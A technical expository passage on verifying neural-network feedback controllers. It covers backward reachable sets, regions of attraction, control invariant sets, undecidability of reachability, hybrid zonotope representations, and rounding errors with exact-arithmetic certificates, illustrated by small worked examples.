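Let Uₜ be the union of P₀ through Pₜ, the states that visit the target T within t steps. Uₜ₊₁ is the union of T and the preimage of Uₜ. If Uₜ₊₁ equals Uₜ, every later step repeats the same calculation and adds no new states, so Uₜ contains every state that ever enters the target. If the target is unsafe and Uₜ does not overlap the starting set X₀, the system is safe for all time.

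The loop x⁺ = |x| − 1 never leaves the interval [−1, 1] once it starts there. If we consider only states in this interval and the target is [−0.25, 0.5], the first backward step adds [−1, −0.75] and [0.75, 1]. The second gives [−0.25, 0.25], which already lies in the target, so the computation is complete.

The folding loop, which doubles x up to 0.5 and maps it to 2 − 2x above that, never reaches this point. With the target [0.6, 0.8], the state 0.7/2ᵗ doubles at every step and first enters the target after t steps. Every backward step therefore adds at least one new state.

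### Growing a region of attraction

Vincent and Schwager compute a region of attraction by starting from a small set around the equilibrium and enlarging it by stepping backward in time. They adapt a framework from *Reachability analysis of discrete-time systems with disturbances* by Rakovic, Kerrigan and colleagues (2006).

The program first looks for equilibria. On region k the closed loop is x⁺ = Cₖx + dₖ, so an equilibrium satisfies

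(I − Cₖ)x = dₖ.

The program solves this equation for each region k and keeps a solution only if it is unique and lies in the region's interior. The equilibrium is stable if all eigenvalues of Cₖ have magnitude below one, since repeated multiplication by Cₖ then shrinks any small deviation to zero.

As an example, take the plant x⁺ = 2x + u with the controller

u = 1 − ReLU(1.5x + 1) + ReLU(1.5x − 1),

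which is −1.5x clipped to the range from −1 to 1. It has three regions:

| Region | Closed loop | Solution | Eigenvalue | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −2/3 | x⁺ = 2x + 1 | −1 | 2 | unstable |
| −2/3 ≤ x ≤ 2/3 | x⁺ = 0.5x | 0 | 0.5 | stable |
| x ≥ 2/3 | x⁺ = 2x − 1 | 1 | 2 | unstable |

The next step is to build a seed, a polyhedron around the stable equilibrium that the loop maps into itself. The seed must lie inside the region, where a single affine function describes the motion. One way to build it is to take a box around the equilibrium and keep only the states whose later states, computed with Cₖ and dₖ, also stay in the box. Because Cₖ is stable, checking this takes finitely many steps. Vincent and Schwager use existing methods for stable linear systems, then scale the polyhedron to fit the region. In the example, [−0.5, 0.5] is a seed because the loop maps it to [−0.25,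 0.25].

The program then takes the seed as the target and steps backwards. In the example this gives

P₁ = [−0.75, 0.75], P₂ = [−0.875, 0.875],

and in general an interval that reaches to 1 − 0.5ᵗ⁺¹ on both sides. The full region of attraction contains all states strictly between −1 and 1. The sets approach it but never equal it, because −1 and 1 are themselves equilibria and do not belong to it.

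The condition that the equilibrium lies in the interior of a region matters. On a boundary, two or more matrices act near the equilibrium, and stable matrices do not guarantee a stable loop. Consider

x₁⁺ = −0.3x₁ + x₂ + u, x₂⁺ = −0.9x₁, u = −1.3ReLU(x₁).

The origin lies on the boundary x₁ = 0, and the matrices on both sides have eigenvalues of magnitude 0.95. Yet the state (−1, −0.74) moves in three steps to about (−1.26, −0.93), which is in the same direction from the origin but 1.26 times as far away. This repeats every three steps, so the state's distance from the origin grows without limit.

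The condition also excludes some stable equilibria. The earlier loop that halves positive states and multiplies negative ones by 0.8 converges to 0 from every starting state, but the procedure does not find this equilibrium because 0 lies on the boundary between the two regions. An engineer would have to find a seed by a separate argument.

### Why the run can stop at any step

Suppose that the seed S is invariant, meaning that the loop maps it into itself, and that every state in S converges to the equilibrium. A state in Pₜ is in S after t steps, so it converges too. Computing Pₜ therefore certifies convergence for every state in it, without further backward steps.

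Each Pₜ is also invariant. If x is in Pₜ, its trajectory is in S after t steps and, because S is invariant, also after t + 1. The trajectory from the next state x⁺ is therefore in S after t steps, so x⁺ belongs to Pₜ. The same argument shows that Pₜ lies inside Pₜ₊₁, which need not hold when the target is not invariant.

Stopping early therefore gives a smaller region of attraction, but every state in it still converges. With enough steps, the region includes any given state that converges, because that state's trajectory must eventually enter the seed. If X₀ is closed and bounded and all of its states converge, a finite number of steps covers it.

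This can turn a finite computation into a safety guarantee for all time. Suppose X₀ lies in Pₜ and the seed does not overlap the unsafe set. Every trajectory from X₀ stays in the seed from step t onwards, so it can enter the unsafe set only before step t. It is then enough to check that X₀ does not overlap the unsafe set or any of its first t − 1 backward sets. In the clipped example, X₀ = [−0.9, 0.9] lies in P₃ = [−0.9375, 0.9375], so for any unsafe set outside the seed, only the starting states and the next two steps need checking.

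The usual alternative is to search for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that decreases along every trajectory. The search can fail even if the system is stable, and Vincent and Schwager cite very small piecewise affine systems for which several search methods fail. One method based on linear programming would need about 400,000 variables for the taxiing loop. The backward method avoids the search, but the computation per step grows with the number of pieces.

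### Shrinking towards a control invariant set

For control invariant sets, a common method works from the outside. Let X be the set of allowed states, U the set of allowed inputs and x⁺ = f(x, u) the plant. The recursion starts with X₀ = X, which here stands for all allowed states and not just the starting ones. It then computes

Xᵢ₊₁ = all x in X for which some u in U gives f(x, u) in Xᵢ.

Xᵢ contains the states that suitable inputs can keep inside the limits for i more steps. These sets never grow as i increases. If Xᵢ₊₁ equals Xᵢ, every state in Xᵢ has an input that keeps the next state in Xᵢ, so the set is control invariant. It is the largest such set within the limits, because the recursion never removes a state that inputs can keep inside forever.

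If f is piecewise affine, the preimage of Xᵢ is a union of polyhedra in the combined space of states and inputs. The program then has to project each polyhedron onto the state space by eliminating u from its inequalities. This kind of operation takes a lot of computation, and inverting a fixed controller avoids it.

Stopping early is less useful here than for a region of attraction. Every state outside Xᵢ will leave the limits within i steps, whatever the inputs, but a state inside Xᵢ may still leave later.

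The recursion may also never finish, even for a linear plant with one state variable. An example is x⁺ = 2x + u with inputs between −1 and 1 and the limits |x| ≤ 3. An input can bring the next state into [−r, r] exactly when |x| ≤ (r + 1)/2. The successive bounds on |x| are therefore 3, 2, 1.5, 1.25 and so on, approaching 1 without reaching it. The largest control invariant set is [−1, 1], but none of the computed sets is control invariant. If the limits are |x| ≤ 0.8 instead, the first step removes nothing and the recursion stops.

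Some methods for linear systems avoid this problem. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets* (2016) computes an outer approximation to any desired precision by allowing an arbitrarily small violation of the limits, and gives a second method for an inner approximation. *Invariant Approximations of the Maximal Invariant Set or "Encircling the Square"* (Raković and Fiacchini, 2008) gives a recursion for systems without a free input in which every intermediate set is invariant. For piecewise affine systems, one can again grow a seed set backwards. In the example, the seed [−0.5, 0.5] grows to [−0.75, 0.75] and then to [−0.875, 0.875], and each of these sets is control invariant.

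### Comparing two unions of polyhedra

The stopping test checks whether Xᵢ and Xᵢ₊₁, both unions of polyhedra, are equal. Since Xᵢ₊₁ lies inside Xᵢ, the program only has to check whether the set difference Xᵢ ∖ Xᵢ₊₁ is empty. Comparing the lists of polyhedra is not enough, because different lists can describe the same set.

To subtract a polyhedron Q with m inequalities from a polyhedron P, the program groups the points of P outside Q according to the first inequality of Q they violate. One part violates the first inequality, another satisfies the first but violates the second, and so on. This gives at most m disjoint parts, many of which are usually empty. To subtract a union of polyhedra, the program subtracts the first from P, then the second from every remaining part, and continues until it has subtracted them all or nothing remains. In the worst case, each subtraction multiplies the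 number of parts by m.

The double integrator with u = −ReLU(p + v) gives a small example. We can test whether the square |p| ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 1 is invariant by subtracting its one-step backward set from it. Subtracting the piece 0 ≤ p + v ≤ 2, |p| ≤ 1 leaves the part of the square with p + v < 0. Subtracting the piece −1 ≤ p + v ≤ 0, |v| ≤ 1 then leaves the part with p + v < −1, a triangle with corners (−1, −1), (0, −1) and (−1, 0). The square is therefore not invariant, because states in this triangle leave it in one step. From (−0.8, −0.8), for example, the next position is −1.6.

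The differences contain strict inequalities. Kerrigan and colleagues note that computers cannot represent these exactly. A program can instead maximize the amount by which a point violates the inequality. If the maximum is zero, only a boundary remains, so the part is empty.

### The learned pendulum

Vincent and Schwager applied the shrinking recursion to a network trained to imitate a pendulum with a motor at its pivot. Here the network models the plant, and the torque is a free input. The pendulum has a mass of 1 kilogram and a length of 1 metre. The angle θ runs from −180° to 180° with 0° upright, the angular velocity is at most 180° per second in either direction, and the torque is at most 5 newton metres.

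Marching found 217 regions in the three-dimensional space of angle, velocity and torque. Vincent and Schwager passed these regions to a Matlab toolbox for control and polyhedral geometry, which Herceg, Kvasnica and colleagues (2013) describe in *Multi-Parametric Toolbox 3.0*. The recursion converged after 61 steps and 10 hours on a desktop computer with two processors and 64 gigabytes of memory. The final control invariant set consists of 958 polyhedra.

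That is nearly ten minutes per step for a network with fewer regions than the oscillator's. Listing 217 regions should take only seconds, so projections and set operations probably took most of the time.

The set has three disconnected parts. From the middle part, the motor can keep the pendulum from swinging all the way down. From the two outer parts, the motor can't bring the pendulum back upright, but it can stop the pendulum from passing through the lowest position, which the limits forbid.

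The gaps exist because the motor is too weak to hold the pendulum still at every angle. It would have to balance a gravitational torque of 9.81·sin θ newton metres, but it can supply at most 5, which is enough only within about 31° of upright or of hanging straight down. At angles in between, the pendulum has to keep moving, and only some combinations of angle and velocity keep it within the limits. The two outer parts are separate because the domain ends at −180° and 180°, which describe the same position. A convex set containing all three parts would include states from which the pendulum cannot stay within the limits.

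### A controller that runs a computer program

The pendulum recursion stopped, but no one could have been sure of this in advance. For the question of whether a system ever reaches a target, there is a proof that no general method exists. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, show that it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every plant, ReLU controller, starting set and target. The result holds even under these restrictions:

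- The plant is x⁺ = u, so A is zero and B is the identity matrix.
- The state has three variables, and the network has three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and integer weights.
- There is a single starting state.
- The target fixes one state variable at a given whole number.

The width of the layers has no limit.

The proof turns any program for a two-counter machine into such a network. This machine has two counters, each holding a non-negative whole number, and a numbered list of instructions. An instruction can add one to a counter, subtract one unless the counter is zero, jump to another line if a counter is zero, or stop. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it ever stops.

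The three state variables are the current line number q and the counters c₀ and c₁. One time step of the closed loop executes one instruction. To find out whether the program is at line i, the network can compute

aᵢ = ReLU(ReLU(q − i + 1) − 2ReLU(q − i)),

which is 1 if q = i and 0 for every other whole number.

Consider a program with three lines. Line 0 adds one to c₀. Line 1 jumps back to line 0 if c₁ is zero, and otherwise continues to line 2, where the program stops. A ReLU network can execute it as

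q⁺ = q + a₀ + a₁ − 2ReLU(a₁ − c₁), c₀⁺ = c₀ + a₀, c₁⁺ = c₁.

At line 1 with c₁ = 0, the last term of q⁺ is −2, which sends the program back to line 0. If c₁ is at least one, that term is zero and the program moves on to line 2, where nothing changes. The loop starts at (0, 0, 0), and the target is q = 2. Since c₁ stays zero, this program repeats its first two lines forever and never reaches the target.

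Schilling and Zimmermann build a network for any program in a similar way, with one block of neurons per instruction. All blocks run in parallel, but only the block for the current instruction changes the state. The others return it unchanged, and the output layer subtracts the extra copies. The closed loop reaches the target exactly when the program stops. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, so none can decide reachability for all such loops.

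They also prove the result for networks with one hidden layer. Such a network needs seven time steps to do what the six-layer network does in one, and it stores the intermediate values as additional state variables. The number of state variables then grows with the program, while the six-layer version always has three.

Similar proofs for recurrent neural networks go back to the 1990s, and Schilling and Zimmermann say their own construction is mainly of pedagogical value.

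### What an algorithm can still decide

For a linear plant and a ReLU controller, an algorithm can still compute each Pₜ and test whether the next step adds any state to the union. If it adds none, no later step will either, so the union covers all time. If it adds some, no algorithm can always tell whether a later step will add a state from X₀.

If some state in X₀ reaches the target, the backward steps find it in finite time, but if none does, the computation may run forever without showing that the target is unreachable from X₀. Schilling and Zimmermann call such problems semi-decidable, and prove that reachability remains semi-decidable for plants that switch between several linear modes.

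The counters in their proof can grow without limit, but confining the state to a bounded set does not help in general. In *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2001) store the memory of a Turing machine, a standard model of a computer, in the digits of the two coordinates of a point in the unit square. Each instruction acts as an affine function on a small box. The boxes do not touch, so a single continuous piecewise affine function, and hence a ReLU network, can match the affine function on every box. The construction requires coordinates with unlimited precision.

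Regions of attraction have a similar limit. Blondel and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every loop of the form x⁺ = clip(Ax), whether all trajectories converge to the origin. Here clip limits each coordinate to between −1 and 1. If all trajectories do converge, this can again be confirmed in finite time. Searching for a repeating cycle does not always reveal a failure to converge, because some of these loops have trajectories that don't converge to the origin, yet have no cycle other than the origin.

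The number of state variables makes a difference, as results for general piecewise affine systems show:

| State variables | Does a given state ever reach another given state? | Do all trajectories converge to the origin, if the system is continuous? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | open in 2025, even with two pieces | decidable |
| 2 | undecidable | open in 2001 |
| 3 | undecidable | undecidable |

The middle column follows *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (Varonka and Watanabe, 2025), and the last column follows Blondel and colleagues. The question in the middle column is decidable in any dimension when the map is a single affine function. *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (2023) shows that the question is also decidable for one variable and two pieces if no two states have the same successor.

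Varonka and Watanabe study a class of piecewise affine functions from decision theory whose trajectories all converge to one known equilibrium. They prove that it is decidable in any dimension whether a given state reaches a target other than the equilibrium. After enough steps, the trajectory stays closer to the equilibrium than the target is, so the search can stop. If the target is the equilibrium itself, the question is harder, because a trajectory can converge to a state without ever reaching it. They solve this case completely in two dimensions, but only for some starting states in higher dimensions.

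## Can the exact set be stored without listing its pieces?

Listing the folding loop's backward set after 20 steps takes more than a million intervals. A hybrid zonotope can store the same set exactly with 101 continuous variables, 20 binary variables and 80 equations. *Hybrid zonotopes* (Bird, Pangborn and colleagues, 2021) introduced this representation for systems that switch between several linear modes. Zhang and colleagues then used it for the backward sets of linear plants with ReLU controllers.

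The compact form is quick to build, but many questions about the finished set then require a search through the pieces hidden inside it.

### Continuous and binary variables

The folding loop's one-step backward set for the target [0.6, 0.8] is [0.3, 0.4] ∪ [0.6, 0.7]. A single formula covers both intervals:

x = 0.5 + 0.05ξ + 0.15s,

where ξ can be any number from −1 to 1 and s is either −1 or 1. The binary variable s selects the interval, and ξ selects the point within it. The two-step set has four intervals and needs one more binary variable:

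x = 0.5 + 0.025ξ + 0.25s₁ + 0.075s₂.

In general, a hybrid zonotope contains all points

c + Gξ + Fs, where Lξ + Ms = q.

Here ξ is a list of g continuous variables between −1 and 1, and s is a list of b binary variables, each −1 or 1. The vectors c and q and the matrices G, F, L and M are fixed. For each choice of s, the values of ξ that satisfy the equations form a slice of the cube of possible ξ, and the formula maps this slice to a convex polytope. The whole set is therefore a union of up to 2ᵇ polytopes. Some choices of s give no polytope because no ξ satisfies the equations.

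Bird and colleagues also prove the converse, that any finite union of bounded polytopes is a hybrid zonotope. A hybrid zonotope can't represent unbounded pieces because ξ is confined to a cube, so the analysis has to restrict the state to a bounded set X.

### From one neuron to the whole controller

The graph of a function is the set of all pairs of an input and its output. For a single ReLU with input z between −α and β, the graph consists of two line segments. One runs along the z-axis from −α to 0, and the other rises diagonally from the origin to (β, β). Zhang and colleagues join them with one binary variable. If r is the neuron's output, their formula amounts to

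r = (β/2)(1 − ξ₂), z = r − (α/2)(ξ₁ + s),

with the equations

ξ₁ + ξ₃ = 1 − s, ξ₂ + ξ₄ = 1 + s.

If s = 1, the second equation requires ξ₂ + ξ₄ = 2, which is possible only if both equal 1. Then the output r is zero and z ranges from −α to 0 as ξ₁ varies freely, so the neuron is off. If s = −1, the first equation requires ξ₁ = 1. Then z = r, and both range from 0 to β as ξ₂ varies, so the neuron is on.

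One more equation per neuron connects it to the previous layer by setting z equal to the neuron's weighted sum of that layer's outputs. Each neuron therefore adds four continuous variables, one binary variable and three equations. Encoding every layer this way gives the graph of the controller, which is the set of all pairs (x, u) with x in X and u = π(x).

*Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) gave an earlier exact construction, but its size grew exponentially with the number of neurons. The first version of the backward method by Zhang and colleagues needed six continuous variables and five equations per neuron. The published version removes two redundant variables and two equations. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) uses a different construction with the same counts as the published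 version.

The bounds α and β must cover every value that z can take on X. If they are too tight, the formula omits part of the graph, and the backward set loses states without warning.

### The backward set in closed form

A state x belongs to the one-step backward set if Ax + Bu lies in the target T, where u is the controller's output at x. The target is also a hybrid zonotope, with its own variables. Zhang and colleagues add n equations, one per state variable, that set Ax + Bu equal to a point of T, and then keep only the part of the formula that gives x. This construction is their main theorem. It requires no list of regions and no optimization, only multiplying matrices and copying the results into larger ones.

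As an example, suppose the double integrator has the controller u = −ReLU(p + v), the target is the square |p| ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 1, and X is the square |p| ≤ 4, |v| ≤ 4. The description has two continuous variables for the state, four for the neuron and two for the target, plus one binary variable s and five equations. Setting s = 1 gives the parallelogram where the neuron is off, and s = −1 gives the one where it is on.

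For the next step, the set just computed takes the place of T. If X and T are boxes and the controller has N hidden neurons, the t-step set has

- t(n + 4N) + n continuous variables,
- tN binary variables,
- t(3N + n) equations.

Every step adds the same number of variables and equations, so the description grows linearly with the number of steps, even when the number of pieces grows exponentially. For the folding loop, n and N are both 1, which gives the 101 variables and 80 equations for 20 steps.

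The description stays small because it contains t copies of the controller and the plant, followed by the target, and works nothing out in advance. The network's weights, the plant matrices and the target already determine the backward set without listing its pieces. A hybrid zonotope puts this information in a form that optimization software can search and further set operations can use.

### Two experiments with a 15-neuron controller

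Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the double integrator and on a ground robot that moves in a plane. They trained both controllers to imitate model predictive control, which chooses each control input by optimizing over the next few steps. Both controllers have hidden layers of ten and five neurons and limit each control input to between −1 and 1.

| | Double integrator | Robot |
|---|---|---|
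| State variables | 2 | 4 |
| Continuous variables, five steps | 352 | 404 |
| Binary variables, five steps | 85 | 95 |
| Equations, five steps | 265 | 305 |
| Time to build all five sets | 0.045 s | 0.012 s |
| Time to check them against the starting set | 0.64 s | 0.75 s |

The binary variables include those for the saturation neurons that enforce the input limits. Going from two state variables to four makes little difference here, but it would matter much more for a list of the pieces, because a layer of 15 neurons can create at most 121 regions in two dimensions and 1,941 in four.

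For the double integrator, the unsafe set contains positions from 4.5 to 5 with velocities from −0.25 to 0.25. The starting set contains positions from −1.25 to 0.25 with velocities from 0.4 to 0.6. None of the five exact backward reachable sets overlaps the starting set, so the system is safe for five steps.

Zhang and colleagues ran two approximate methods by Rober and colleagues on the same problem. These methods replace the controller with affine bounds and solve linear programs to find boxes that contain the backward sets. The two methods took 1.23 and 11.7 seconds, and both raised a false alarm because their boxes overlapped the starting set.

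The accuracy comparison is more convincing than the speed comparison. The 0.045 seconds covers only building the exact sets. Checking them brings the total to about 0.68 seconds, whereas checking whether two boxes overlap takes almost no time. With checking included, the exact method was still faster, but by factors of about 2 and 17 rather than 27 and 260. The programs were also written in different languages, Matlab for the exact method and Python for the approximate ones.

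### What it costs to use the set

Bird and colleagues write that the complexity of a hybrid zonotope "is then encountered when the resulting set is analyzed". For example, a safety check must determine whether Pₜ overlaps the starting set X₀. Adding equations that place x in X₀ gives another hybrid zonotope, and the system is safe at step t if that new set is empty. Zhang and colleagues test this with a mixed-integer linear program. The program lets the continuous variables take any value and minimizes the largest of their absolute values. The set is empty exactly when this minimum is greater than 1. Otherwise, the solution contains a starting state from which the system enters the unsafe set.

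Solvers usually handle such programs by branch and bound. They first allow every binary variable to take any value between −1 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If that program has no solution, the set is empty. Otherwise, the solver picks one binary variable, fixes it at −1 in one branch and at 1 in the other, and repeats the process on each branch. In the worst case it tries every combination.

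The double integrator's 85 binary variables have about 4 × 10²⁵ combinations. For 85 neurons and two state variables, the planning estimate Nⁿ/n! suggests only about 3,600 regions, so nearly all the combinations are empty. The solver finished in 0.64 seconds because it can discard huge numbers of combinations with a single linear program.

This won't always work so well. Reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete and building the hybrid zonotope takes only polynomial time, so testing whether it is empty must be NP-hard in general.

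A list of pieces and a hybrid zonotope make different questions easy:

| Question | List of pieces | Hybrid zonotope |
|---|---|---|
| Does the set overlap X₀? | one linear program per piece, until one has a solution | one mixed-integer program |
| How far does it extend in a given direction? | one linear program per piece | one mixed-integer program, solved to optimality |
| What is its volume? | add up the pieces, counting overlaps once | list the pieces, or estimate from samples |
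| What does it look like? | draw each piece | list the pieces, then draw them |
| What is the set one step earlier? | combine every region with every piece | add one block of variables and equations |

Testing whether a given state belongs to a hybrid zonotope also requires a mixed-integer program in general. For a backward set, it is much easier to simulate the closed loop from that state for t steps and check whether it ends in the target. The starting state determines every neuron's input, so no search is needed. Random samples are therefore quick to test too. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*, estimate volumes by sampling.

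When the target is a goal, we need to check whether Pₜ contains all of X₀. Set subtraction can do this if Pₜ is stored as a list of polyhedra. A general test for hybrid zonotopes would construct the complement of Pₜ, which makes the description larger. The closed loop again allows a shortcut, because each state has only one successor. If the target is a polyhedron and no trajectory leaves X, we can solve one mixed-integer program per target inequality to find its largest violation after t steps over all starting states in X₀. If none of these maxima is positive, every starting state reaches the goal.

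### A direct comparison with a list

Bird and colleagues compared the two kinds of storage on buildings with thermostats. These systems have no neural network and the computation runs forwards, but the pieces multiply for a similar reason. Each heater switches on below 22 °C and off above 24 °C, so a set of possible temperatures splits whenever only part of it has crossed a threshold. The table shows the results for 100 time steps:

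| Rooms | Heaters | Sets in the list | Time for the list | Binary variables | Time to build | Binary variables after reduction | Time including reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 17 | 8 s | 300 | 0.2 s | 19 | 2.5 s |
| 6 | 2 | 285 | 119 s | 600 | 0.8 s | 29 | 10.4 s |
| 9 | 3 | 13,590 | 10,016 s | 900 | 2.2 s | 64 | 222 s |
| 12 | 4 | unfinished | over 20 hours | 1,200 | 3.9 s | 58 | 3,270 s |

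Having many questions to answer does not necessarily justify listing the pieces. In the nine-room building, a single question about the list can require solving 13,590 linear programs, and the average time per question rose sharply. Using the reduced hybrid zonotope was fastest. A short list could still be worth computing, particularly if its pieces are simple polyhedra in two dimensions.

A third method, writing the building's rules directly as the constraints of a mixed-integer program, did almost as well as the unreduced hybrid zonotope. Writing the constraints took about 0.7 seconds for every building, and its answers took a similar time. An engineer could do the same with a ReLU controller for a single safety check. Hybrid zonotopes have the advantage of producing a set that the next computation can use, and toolboxes such as *zonoLAB* (2023) already implement the operations.

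### Removing binary variables

The reduction in the table relies on a record of which combinations of binary values are non-empty. When a new step adds binary variables, the program extends only those combinations. It then looks for variables whose values depend linearly on the others in every non-empty combination, and replaces them with the corresponding linear expressions.

In a smaller example by Bird and colleagues, a system switches between two linear modes and runs for 15 steps. The set of possible states straddles the switching boundary only once, at step 3. After that, the mode of each half is determined, so the later binary variables repeat earlier information. The program reduces the 15 binary variables to one, and the 32,768 combinations to the two that occur.

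However, this method has to find every non-empty combination, which is the enumeration that the compact form was meant to avoid. The 12-room building had 410,605 combinations, and finding them took 92% of the total time. A list would need fewer pieces, because the compact description also splits when a temperature crosses a threshold without switching the heater. Neurons whose boundaries do not affect a backward set cause the same kind of unnecessary splitting.

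Bounds on the neurons' inputs reduce the number of binary variables with less computation, because only neurons that can switch between active and inactive on the states under study need one. Finding the tightest bounds would take two mixed-integer programs per neuron, so Zhang and Xu, in their work on recurrent networks, use CROWN, a fast method that propagates linear bounds through the network. Loose bounds can leave some unnecessary binary variables but do not make the final set less exact.

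Their largest example is a system of two carts joined by springs and dampers, with four state variables. A recurrent network with four memory units represents the plant, and one with eight represents the controller. When the initial set of states is small, describing the fifth state takes only nine binary variables, compared with 48 if every memory unit had its own binary variable at each of the four transitions.

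This saving is usually smaller for backward sets. A forward computation only needs to cover the starting set, while a backward one typically covers all of X, where more neurons can switch. Zhang and Xu therefore generally prefer forward analysis for safety checks and use backward sets to find the starting states that lead to a failure. When only failures from X₀ matter, restricting the first state to X₀ removes part of this disadvantage. Zhang and Xu do this in the cart example.

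### Giving up some exactness

If too many binary variables remain, a program can let some of them take any value between −1 and 1. For a single neuron, this replaces the two line segments with the triangle between them, which has area αβ/2. Zhang and Xu keep binary variables for the neurons with the largest triangles, up to a limit the user chooses, and relax the rest. Raising the limit never makes the set larger, and the set is exact again once every neuron that can switch has a binary variable.

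With no binary variables left, every check becomes a linear program. The relaxed set is not always the tightest convex relaxation of the exact backward set, although Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it is. In the one-neuron double integrator with |p| ≤ 4 and |v| ≤ 4, z lies between −8 and 8. At the state (−2, 3), z is 1, and the triangle allows any output r from 1 to 4.5. With r = 3, the next state would be (−0.5, 0), which is in the target, so the relaxed set includes (−2, 3). The true output is 1, which leads to (0.5, 2), outside the target. The convex hull of the exact set, the smallest convex set that contains it, also excludes (−2, 3), because v − 2p is 7 at this state but at most 5 anywhere in the exact set.

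*Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) calls a hybrid zonotope sharp if relaxing its binary variables gives exactly its convex hull. The graph of a single ReLU is sharp, but the example shows that adding the plant and the target can destroy sharpness. Sharpness also matters for exact computations, because branch and bound starts from the relaxed problem and can discard more combinations at once when the relaxation is tighter.

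Tighter bounds on z exclude (−2, 3). Every state in the example's exact set has z between −1 and 2, and with these bounds the triangle limits r to at most 4/3 when z is 1. Zhang and colleagues used bounds of −400 and 400 for every neuron in their double integrator experiment, so tighter bounds might have reduced the 0.64 seconds spent on checking.

Another approach shrinks the network before building the set. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) removes neurons that contribute little to the next layer and bounds the resulting error. The reduced network has a smaller description, but the set is no longer exact for the original controller.

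### The sizes reached so far

The examples with neural networks are still small. The two exact backward computations with separate controllers used 15 hidden neurons and five steps. Zhang, Zhang and Xu went back eight steps with another 15-neuron controller and again found that the description's size grew linearly, though their plant was nonlinear and the sets were outer approximations. The 50-step pendulum computation goes back further but has no separate controller. The VerticalCAS description is larger, with 842 binary variables, but was used only for a forward computation.

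Recent work has mostly tried to reduce the number of binary variables and has not yet demonstrated exact backward sets for much larger controllers. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a verification tool that includes hybrid zonotopes and reports that they work only for small networks so far because the mixed-integer programs are hard to solve. *pyspect* (2025), a toolbox that also supports hybrid zonotopes, warns that the growing number of variables can make later computations more demanding.

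## What does exact mean on a real computer and for a real plant?

The backward sets described so far are exact when an ideal network controls a perfectly linear plant and the computation has no rounding. In practice, programs round numbers, disturbances alter the plant's state, and the matrices A and B only approximate the real plant. Any of these can lead to a wrong conclusion about safety from a set that is supposed to be exact.

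### How rounding can lose a region

Marching depends on linear programs, which Vincent and Schwager solve with GLPK. Such solvers normally use floating-point arithmetic and accept small violations of an inequality, often up to about 10⁻⁶. A marching program also has to delete duplicate inequalities, and because of rounding, it usually finds them by checking whether their coefficients agree within a tolerance.

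Suppose the plant is x⁺ = x + u and the controller is almost a switch:

u = 10⁷·ReLU(x) − 10⁷·ReLU(x − 10⁻⁷).

It has three regions, one of them very thin:

| Region | Closed loop |
|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | x⁺ = x |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 10⁻⁷ | x⁺ = (10⁷ + 1)x |
| x ≥ 10⁻⁷ | x⁺ = x + 1 |

If the unsafe target is [0.4, 0.6], only the states between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 6 × 10⁻⁸ enter it in one step. Suppose the walk starts at x = 1, where both neurons are on and the inequalities are x ≥ 0 and x ≥ 10⁻⁷. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the program treats these as duplicates and may keep only x ≥ 0. In that case it crosses the boundary at 0, flips both neurons because their boundaries appear to be the same, and enters the region x ≤ 0. It never tests the thin region between 0 and 10⁻⁷, so it reports an empty backward set.

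Another program might keep both inequalities but discard any region thinner than the tolerance. Starting from x = 1, it enters the thin region, which is 10⁻⁷ wide, discards it as flat and stops, so it never explores x ≤ 0. If the target is [−0.6, −0.4], the exact one-step backward set is that same interval, but this program again reports an empty set.

The proof that marching finds every region assumes that marching crosses every facet correctly. If marching misses a neighbour, it also misses every region that it can't reach by another route. There is never another route when the system has only one state variable, and although there usually is one when it has more, this isn't guaranteed.

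On a bounded domain, checking that the volumes of the regions add up to the volume of the domain can reveal large omissions. The second program fails this test on [−1, 1], because its only region has a length of about 1 and the domain has a length of 2. The first program would pass, because it has assigned the thin region to a neighbouring region.

A lost sliver matters less if the controller's gains are moderate, because its states then have next states close to those of their neighbours outside it. But the error can grow in later backward steps. If the closed loop sends a whole region to one point, and that point lies in the missing sliver, the region will be missing from the set computed in the next backward step.

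Rounding can also create pieces that do not exist. For example, a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ may accept x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10⁻⁷ as compatible. This error is easier to catch, because the solver returns a point that a program can check exactly. A solver that wrongly reports a piece as empty returns no such point, and this is the dangerous error when the target is unsafe.

### Checking the answers in exact arithmetic

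One remedy is to compute with fractions throughout. A weight stored in floating point is a fraction, so this gives the exact regions of the ideal network. But the numbers become very long. A single-precision weight has 24 significant bits, and multiplying numbers adds their lengths. For a controller with three weight matrices over 50 steps, the coefficients are sums of products of 150 weights and can need thousands of bits.

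It is usually cheaper to let a fast solver find the answer and then check only the answer exactly. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, describes certificates for this purpose (PWL stands for piecewise linear). Suppose a solver reports that the inequalities Gv ≤ g have no solution. A certificate for this is a list λ with one multiplier per inequality, such that

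λ ≥ 0, λᵀG = 0, λᵀg < 0.

Multiplying each inequality by its λ and adding the results then gives 0 ≤ λᵀg, which is false because λᵀg is negative. In one of Gokavarapu's examples, the inequalities are z₁ ≤ 1/8, z₂ ≤ 1/8 and −z₁ − z₂ ≤ −1/3. With all multipliers equal to 1, the inequalities add up to 0 ≤ −1/12.

A second kind of certificate proves that an inequality cᵀv ≤ τ follows from the others. It is a vector λ ≥ 0 with λᵀG = cᵀ and λᵀg ≤ τ. Marching could use the first kind to show that a piece is empty and the second to justify deleting a redundant inequality. In the switch example, the checker would reject the deletion of x ≥ 10⁻⁷, because no multiple of x ≥ 0 implies it.

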